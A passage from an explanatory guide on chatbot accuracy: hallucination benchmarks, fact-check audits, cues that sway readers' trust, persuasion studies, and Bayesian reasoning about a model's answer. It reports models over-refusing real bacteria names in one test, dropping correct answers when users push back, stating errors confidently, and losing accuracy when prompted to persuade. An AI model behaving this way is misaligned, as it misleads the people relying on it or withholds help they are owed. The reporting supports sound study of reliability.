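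Claude Opus 5.5 comes second to Carbon on the net score, with 48 at its max setting. Its accuracy was 66% at a slightly lower setting. If its accuracy is about the same at max, 18% of its responses were wrong and about 79% of the answers it gave were right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

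A model's AA-Omniscience index can rise because it gives more right answers or fewer wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra led the older version in September, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave it an index of 44 at its high setting and Fable 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate at max effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5.5's index was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mostly to greater knowledge, with only a modest fall in hallucination.

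The best index on the original questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September 2026. A figure from a year ago is therefore probably too pessimistic for the best current models. It may still be about right for a small or free model, or for a chatbot that runs a good model at a low setting.

These scores call for some caution. A language model does the grading, though Jackson and colleagues chose the original grader because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives did. Models might also have learned the published questions during training, but there is little sign of that so far. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

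A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how reliable its facts are. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad set of other tests but poorly on this one, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Models from three companies led the six subject areas, so the best model for a legal question may not be the best for a medical one.

### Audits of chatbots in everyday use

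Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing a series of chatbot audits in October 2026. For the first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged each response on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

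The chatbots gave accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Some presented an old figure or policy as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. An audit that asks each question only once would miss this inconsistency. But 22 questions are a narrow sample however often the auditors repeat them, and the audit gives its overall findings in words, not as a percentage that a reader could apply elsewhere.

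The best-known audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, gives a much worse impression. According to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries each put 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Above the Law presents this as how often the assistants misrepresent the news.

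Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the rate of significant problems as 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. These figures average 45%, or 34% without Gemini. Most of Gemini's failures concerned sources. It misattributed something or gave no source in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. An answer without a source is harder to check, but it may be entirely true.

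The German broadcaster DW reported its own part of the audit separately. It found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions and problems with accuracy in 29%. The accuracy figure is the relevant one for judging whether a news answer is true. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

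Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes another audit, which tested six commercial chatbots on news stories from six regional BBC services. The chatbots did worse on Hindi news than on the rest. They relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in another language, and they cited the English Wikipedia more than any other source. An error rate measured on English questions may therefore be too low for someone who asks about local news in another language.

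The British consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools on everyday questions about topics such as money and travel. Its *Can you trust AI* concludes that the tools are useful for basic research but make too many inaccurate and misleading statements. TechRound reports overall scores of 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI, which came last. These scores rate overall performance, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were false.

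One of the Which? questions deliberately gave the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

### A test with invented microbes

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would claim to know about bacteria that don't exist. They made up 200 names in four groups of 50. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others were invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*.

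They then asked 57 models from 2023 to 2025 to rate the available knowledge about each species as limited, moderate or extensive. They told the models to respond "NA" if the name did not belong to a real bacterium. Any other rating counted as a hallucination, so a model could fail the test without inventing any details about the microbe.

Across all the models, 33.6% of responses were hallucinations. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small model. GPT-5's rate was 2.5% and Grok 4's was 4%. The overall figure depends on how many weak models the researchers included, and is badly wrong as an estimate for either GPT-5 or the small Llama.

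The wording of the prompt also mattered. Another small model, llama-3-8b-instruct, accepted 98% of the invented names with the shortest of three prompts. It accepted 74% with the longest, which defined each level of knowledge in detail and allowed "NA" as a response.

A good result on this test can also come from excessive caution. When Münch and colleagues gave a smaller panel of models the names of real bacteria, GPT-5-nano answered "NA" about twice as often as the other models did. A model that rejects every unfamiliar name will do very well on a test of fake names but will be less useful for real ones.

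The same study shows that a chatbot may be a good source on one property of a bacterium but almost worthless on another. For real bacteria, the models' average score was 89.8% on whether a species forms spores but only 53.0% on whether it forms biofilms, the layers in which microbes stick to surfaces. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to species with and without the trait, so random guessing would score about 50%.

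### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of questions probably affects the error rate most. AA-Omniscience leaves out questions that most models can answer, and for every name in the microbe test, any answer except "NA" is wrong. Error rates can differ widely even between two benchmarks of short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, while its preview version answered about 41% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

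Two tests by the charity Full Fact illustrate the effect of adversarial questions, which testers choose because they expect the model to fail. None of the chatbots in its ten-week audit repeated the main false claims. But in August 2026, when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online, several models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. Adversarial tests are good for finding weaknesses, but their failure rates don't apply to everyday questions about things like bus fares.

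Web search also changes the rate, because the answer then depends partly on the page the model finds. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly but that giving them selected evidence can help. A benchmark run without web search is therefore likely to overstate the error rate of a chatbot that has found a good source, and is a poor guide to the error rate of one that has found a bad source.

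How a study defines an error can also account for much of its error rate. In the PolitiFact test, each model chose among six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Choosing the rating next to the official one is a much smaller mistake than calling a lie true, and a model picking at random would match the official rating only one time in six. The EBU and BBC audit counted missing sources as problems, and Münch and colleagues counted any claim to know about a fake microbe. None of these definitions is unreasonable, but the percentages measure different things.

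People keep quoting published figures long after the models have changed. An audit in the medical journal *BMJ Open* rated half of 250 chatbot answers to health questions "problematic", and people still cited it in 2026 as evidence of how bad AI health advice is. The audit tested older models with deliberately difficult prompts, and "problematic" is a broader category than "false". It is good evidence that those chatbots could give very bad answers to difficult prompts, but it doesn't show how often current chatbots answer ordinary health questions wrongly or whether their answers are safe. That would take a new audit with ordinary questions.

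### Which rate to borrow

The best starting point is the test whose questions, tools and definition of error come closest to the reader's own case.

| Question | Closest test | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist detail, answered without web search | AA-Omniscience | About 7% to 25% of answers wrong for leading models in late 2026, and about 40% for GPT-5.5 |
| Recent news | EBU and BBC audit | Accuracy problems in 29% of answers to DW's questions, with the assistants of 2025 |
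| A public rule or entitlement in the UK | Full Fact's ten-week audit | Mostly accurate, but no percentage; errors concentrated in outdated rules and differences between the four nations |
| A name that may not exist | Münch and colleagues | 0.5% to 4% for the best models of 2025, over 90% for the worst |
| A well-known, stable fact | None of these | Probably well below the rates above |

The last row covers a large share of what people ask. Testers tend to remove questions that every model gets right, because those questions can't show which model is better. Anyone who applies the AA-Omniscience rate to a question about the capital of Portugal will therefore trust the answer too little. But an answer about a village council's decision is probably riskier than an answer to a typical AA-Omniscience question, since the benchmark draws on published, authoritative sources.

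The error rate depends as much on the model as on the question. A reader who doesn't know which model or setting produced an answer should assume an error rate towards the high end of the range. As the ISA example suggests, she should do the same if her question contained a figure or claim she wasn't sure of, because the rates for straightforward questions don't allow for that.

The benchmark rates also apply to one short answer at a time, while a chatbot usually makes many claims in a single reply. Suppose each claim has a 93% chance of being right, as for Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, and that errors are independent. The chance that a reply with ten such claims contains no error is then 0.93 to the power of 10, or about 48%. In practice, errors tend to cluster and many of the claims will be easier than benchmark questions, so the true figure is often higher. But for a reader relying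 on one date or dose, the relevant rate is the one for that kind of detail, even if the rest of the reply covers things every model gets right.

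## Signs in the text that mislead its readers

Error rates describe large sets of answers. A reader judging a single answer often looks for further clues in its text, such as good writing, length, exact figures, a confident tone or links. To evaluate such a sign, researchers have to measure both how much it raises people's trust and how much more often answers with it are right. A sign misleads readers if it raises their trust more than the accuracy of the answers justifies.

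### Easy reading and familiarity

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements appeared on a white screen in red or blue, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so the ease of reading must have influenced their judgments.

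The effect was small, with a *d* of 0.13, where *d* is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. People also tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies put *d* for repetition at 0.49. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 64% of the time, while a statement in an easy-to-read colour would be rated higher than one in a hard-to-read colour only about 54% of the time.

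These experiments varied colour and repetition, not prose style, so they don't show how much a chatbot's good writing adds to readers' trust. Repetition may matter more. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many models give an answer, explain it and then state it again. The second statement makes the claim more familiar but adds no evidence.

*Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, because the two usually go together. In one of its experiments, easy statements tended to be false during a learning phase, and afterwards participants were less likely to believe easy statements than difficult ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when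 it came from colour. A chatbot's polish shows that the model has learned the language well, which is now true of almost every model. The two studies suggest that readers who grew up with text written by people can probably learn to ignore that polish, but may find it harder to discount a claim they see repeatedly.

### Length and detail

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' internal confidence. In the study, 301 people estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People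 who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, so most of the information in those probabilities did not reach them through the text.

In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence in about nine words. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. The models are old and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so an expert reading a current model's answer might do better.

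Friedman and colleagues tested 15 explanations from GPT-5 with only 24 participants. They planted errors in the final conclusions of seven explanations and left the preceding reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction. Participants often missed the errors. The researchers estimated that participants spotted them 54% of the time in medium-length explanations, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Because the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, each estimate is based on very few questions, and the results are weak evidence that medium length is best.

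An explanation can help a reader who checks it for contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on the wrong ones. A long answer gives the reader more to check, but its length alone is no reason to believe it.

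Precise numbers can also mislead, because a model can add a decimal place to an invented figure as easily as to a real one. In the AA-Omniscience question about coal coke, the wrong answer 28.0 is as precise as the correct 24.8. The decimal place does make an error easier to spot when the claim is checked against a reference work.

### Hedges and confident wording

Readers respond strongly to how sure a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

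| Words before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be. Readers clearly rely less on text that expresses doubt, which would protect them if doubt appeared mainly in text that was wrong.

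In May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, for their paper *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). They labelled an answer as hedged if it contained words such as "I think" or "might". About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without a hedge.

A likelihood ratio shows how little the tone adds. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was about 2.2 times as likely if the answer was wrong:

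$$\frac{0.247}{0.111} \approx 2.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.753}{0.889} \approx 0.85$$

The second ratio, for answers without a hedge, is close to 1, so the absence of a hedge was hardly any evidence that the answer was right. A reader who trusts unhedged answers on the assumption that the model hedges when it is uncertain is assuming something these models mostly didn't do.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 27% contained a hedge, compared with 22% for the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.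 The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and were instructed to be concise, so a commercial chatbot may hedge more.

Even a well-calibrated model misleads readers if it words a 70% guess as a plain fact, as DeVilling (2025) points out in *The Polite Liar*. DeVilling attributes confident wording to training that rewards user satisfaction and gives no weight to truth, but this overlooks the training on problems with checkable answers.

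Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" where confidence was low and "I am sure" where it was high. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, however. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to correct it.

Misplaced hedges can lead people to reject correct information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers hedged all of the incorrect contributions and only those, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. The researchers then placed hedges using an automatic estimate of the system's uncertainty, and 69% of the hedges were on errors. Acceptance of those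 errors fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, while acceptance of correct contributions hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

Out of every 100 such hedges, 69 would be on errors and 31 on correct contributions. At these rates, the hedges would stop people from accepting about 11 errors, but would also make them reject about 12 correct contributions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a false belief does than a missed truth. It may well be worthwhile when the error could be a wrong dose of medicine, but not when it could only be a wrong date in a pub quiz.

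### Confidence given as a number

A reader can ask a model how sure it is and get a figure such as 90%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Moore (2026) found that current models, like people, are less accurate on average than their stated confidence implies.

Models vary widely around this average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 of them on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer gets 0.9 squared, or 0.81, while one that is 60% sure gets 0.36. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. But two models did better than the human tester. This comparison is limited because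 it used only one person and multiple-choice questions, but the result does show that stated confidence can be informative.

The confidence a model states also depends on how someone asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's own or as part of the user's message. The models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, and were better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. A reader who wants a confidence figure can therefore paste the answer into a new chat as if it were her own and ask how likely it is to be right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that confidence calibrated under one prompt may not be calibrated under another, so 80% in one chat may not mean the same as 80% in another.

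A high stated confidence may also mean little more than that the model was inclined to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was generally better at predicting whether a model would answer or abstain than whether its answer was right. When Gemma 3 27B answered SimpleQA questions, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.55 or 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Its internal probabilities scored 0.62. Unless someone has tested a model's stated confidence on similar questions, a figure of 95% is better read as weak evidence for the answer than as a 95% chance that it is right.

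Some interfaces highlight parts of the text to show confidence, but this does not always affect readers as designers intend. In a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that highlighting made people trust an answer less, whether it marked low or high confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on the relations between items in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

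### Links

Li and Aral also tested whether links alone make an answer more trusted. They showed participants answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics from gun control to adult vaccines, with or without references. References raised trust, and by just as much when the links were invalid or invented. Answers also gained trust when the page reported the percentage of users who had found them helpful, although the researchers had picked that figure at random between 65% and 95%.

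In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For one group, the researchers searched the web for relevant pages after the model had written its answer, so the pages cited were not the answer's sources. Another group saw random, unrelated citations taken from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust overall, but random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

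Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. To check a citation, they only had to hold the mouse over its number to see the web address. Participants who checked random links rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers without links. Just seeing the address therefore seems to have removed the boost that irrelevant citations gave to ratings, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

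Links can also help readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, clickable sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. That experiment measured whether people followed the answers, while Li and Aral asked how much people trusted them, which may partly explain the different results. A reader can tell whether a linked page exists and supports the claim only by opening the link.

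### Persuasion and accuracy

The models in these experiments were answering questions. People can also instruct a model to change minds, which it does most effectively by supplying many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

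Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, also made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under others. The team also compared different kinds of post-training:

| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
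|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The first two rows are averages for open-source models. The third row is for a model that OpenAI had changed in ways outsiders can't see, so they can't tell which change made it more persuasive or less accurate.

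The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no positive effect on persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts seems to run short of accurate ones, and readers seem to respond to the number of claims.

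*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a chat about something else, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

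The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

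Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so it is a poor test of whether an answer packed with facts is accurate.

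Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some persuasive models made claims that were, on average, more accurate than those of the human persuaders. In both studies, the models had instructions to argue for one side, so their error rates don't apply to neutral questions. The findings about readers probably do, because a neutral answer can contain just as many claims.

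### What blanket distrust costs

Some people lean toward ignoring everything a chatbot writes. Li and Aral showed participants the same text labeled either as AI output or as ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it, so they were reacting to the label rather than the content.

Rejecting a model's answer helps only if the reader has a better one. In the multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, participants rejected between 19% and 29% of the correct explanations, depending on length.

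Some signs are useful to readers. A model that declines to answer gives up a chance to look helpful, and GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that models can decline mostly the questions they would have gotten wrong. A request for clarification indicates that the question may have more than one answer. If an explanation contradicts itself, at least one part of it is false, whatever the model's tone.

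If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues found, it will hedge about 9 of its right answers and 5 of its wrong ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would throw out more right answers than wrong ones, and would still believe the 15 wrong answers that had no hedge. With a model this accurate, a hedge is a good reason to look the answer up, but not to assume it is false.

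## Weighing one answer, and what to do when it contradicts you

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true. A reader does better to combine how often the model is right about such questions with how likely the claim was before she asked. The rule for combining them comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

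$$\text{odds after the answer} = \text{odds before the answer} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A chance of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a chance of 1% is odds of 1 to 99.

The rates in the worked examples below are illustrative, but real ones can be just as high. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had asked some questions through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and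 found similar results.

### From the model's record to a single claim

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, both when the right answer is yes and when it is no. It is then nine times as likely to answer yes if a claim is true as if it is false. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true, a yes moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, or a 90% chance. If it had a 1% chance, a yes moves the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or only about an 8% chance.

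Counting cases shows where the 8% comes from. Of 1,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, about 10 are true and 990 are false. Because the model gets one question in ten wrong, it answers yes to about 9 of the true claims and 99 of the false ones. Only 9 of its 108 yeses are right, or about 8%.

| Chance that the claim is true before the answer | Chance after a yes from this model |
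|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

A model that is right 90% of the time should make its reader 90% sure of a claim only if the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. The reader doesn't need an exact starting figure. It usually matters only whether the claim was about as likely as not, unlikely, or something that would overturn what nearly everyone in a field believes. The model's answer is useful even for a claim that started at 1%, because it makes the claim about eight times as likely. That may be enough reason to look the claim up, but not to act on it.

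The way a reader phrases a question can weaken the answer as evidence. Suppose she asks "Isn't it true that …?" and the model tends to agree, answering yes 95% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6, so a yes raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only about 61%.

A no from the same model is much stronger evidence than a yes. The model answers no 5% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so a no is eight times as likely if the claim is false. It lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 11%. Anyone who asks a leading question should therefore take a contradiction much more seriously than an agreement.

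### One answer out of many

A model that names a date or a person is choosing from many possible answers, which can make even a mediocre model's answer strong evidence. Take the earlier example of a model that names a stranger's birthday, with its errors spread evenly over the other 364 days, but suppose that it is right 60% of the time. If it names 12 May, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40/364} = 546$$

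This raises the probability of 12 May from 1 in 365 to 60%. The ratio is far higher than the yes-or-no model's 9, even though that model was right more often, because a model with no information about the date could have given any of 364 wrong dates and would hardly ever have given 12 May by chance.

Real errors aren't spread evenly across the calendar. One of the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai was 1 January, a date that people also enter in forms when they don't know the real one. Suppose a quarter of a model's wrong answers are 1 January. The model would then give that date for 10% of people born on other days, and the likelihood ratio for 1 January would fall from 546 to 6. An answer of 1 January would have less than a 2% chance of being right, even though the model still gets about 60% of all birthdays right. Its other answers would be slightly more likely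 to be right, at about 67%, because fewer of the errors would fall on those dates.

Plausible errors also make a reader's own common sense less useful. Suppose she asks for a national statistic, in thousands, and is sure the true figure is between 40 and 60. The model is again right 60% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, only about 2% of them would land in her range, so an answer in the range would be about 99% likely to be right. If all its errors land in the range, an answer that seems reasonable to her is still only 60% likely to be right.

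Language models are probably closer to the model with plausible errors, because they learn what such figures usually look like. *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data*, from Britain's Market Research Society, describes a simple experiment with a question about UK statistics, in which every answer was within the expected range but few were right.

### A surprising result on a calculator

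A student types sin 90 into a calculator, expects 1, and gets 0.894. Her expectation may be wrong, she may have entered something other than what she meant, she may have misread the display, or the calculator may have failed.

In this case she meant to enter 90 degrees, whose sine is 1, but her calculator was in radian mode. A radian is larger than a degree, and a full turn is about 6.28 radians. Ninety radians is therefore a little over 14 full turns, and the calculator correctly gave the sine of that angle as 0.894.

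Suppose a calculator user expects the wrong answer in 2% of her calculations, mistypes something in 3%, and misreads the display in 1%, while the calculator itself fails in one calculation in a million. If only one of these things happens at a time, she will be surprised by just over 6% of her results, and the calculator will cause about one in 60,000 of those surprises. She is therefore right to recheck her keystrokes without suspecting the calculator.

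Calculators aren't perfect. Thimbleby (2000), in *Calculators are needlessly bad*, reviewed a typical model of the time and found a confusing design, inadequate documentation and bad implementation. Some simple calculators work through 2 + 3 × 4 from left to right and display 20, while scientific ones do the multiplication first and display 14. Faults like these make it harder to tell a user's mistake from the machine's. But they are the same every time, so a user can learn them once and allow for them.

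### A surprising answer from a language model

The same reasoning works for a language model, with different numbers. Suppose a reader holds a belief of a kind that turns out wrong 10% of the time. There is a 5% chance that she and the model are dealing with different questions, for example because she means the rule in Scotland and the answer gives the rule in England. The model is wrong 20% of the time. If these causes never occur together, the model contradicts her in 35% of cases, and its own error is the cause in

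$$\frac{20}{10+5+20} \approx 57\%$$

of them. Her belief is at fault in 29% and a misunderstanding in 14%. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the contradictions fall to 16% of cases, and her belief is at fault in 10 out of 16, or about 63%.

The result depends as much on the reader as on the model. In this table, the chance of a misunderstanding stays at 5% throughout.

| How often the reader is wrong | How often the model is wrong | Contradictions due to the reader's belief | Due to a misunderstanding | Due to the model |
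|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 19% | 77% |
| 10% | 20% | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 40% | 20% | 62% | 8% | 31% |
| 10% | 1% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 71% | 14% |

A pharmacist who reads a strange claim about a common drug may be in the top row, while someone who vaguely remembers reading about it in a magazine may be in the third. The same answer from the same model should therefore change their beliefs by very different amounts. In the bottom row, most contradictions are misunderstandings, so two well-informed parties who disagree should first check that they mean the same thing. This takes little effort at any error rate, because the reader only has to compare the year, place, unit and definition in the answer with the ones she had in mind.

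Assuming that the causes never occur together is a simplification. If a reader and a model are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they agree, so the errors go unnoticed. Allowing for this changes little here. Leaving out the misunderstandings, the model's errors account for 67% of contradictions if the two are never wrong together, and 69% if their errors are independent. On a question with many possible answers, both can be wrong in different ways, so a contradiction doesn't guarantee that either is right.

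Someone used to calculators will assume that a surprising answer means she was wrong. If she is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the model is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent, then giving way every time they disagree means abandoning a correct belief in 69% of those cases. At worst, she mistakes nonsense for a discovery. A claim that would be exciting if true is usually improbable, or someone would have established it already. If she asks a model that is right 90% of the time about 1,000 such claims, 10 of them true, and believes every yes, she can expect 108 apparent discoveries, 99 of them false.

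The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct answer because chatbots are known to make things up. A reader who is wrong 10% of the time, and always trusts herself over a model that is wrong 1% of the time, will keep a false belief in 63% of the cases where they disagree. She also loses the main benefit of asking, which is having her false beliefs corrected.

Objecting to the answer doesn't settle who is right, because models often drop correct answers when a user disagrees. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a study in which researchers at University College London found this.

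### When the model makes the entry error

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot often chooses which numbers to use, so it can get the arithmetic right and still give a wrong answer.

One case comes from Full Fact's ten-week audit. The questions included how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the models gave correct figures, according to the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, but on 4 August Google's Gemini answered 12,210. The fact checkers worked out where the number came from. Gemini had taken the total for the year up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July:

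$$14{,}526 - 2{,}316 = 12{,}210$$

The subtraction is correct. But the total included 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one extra day.

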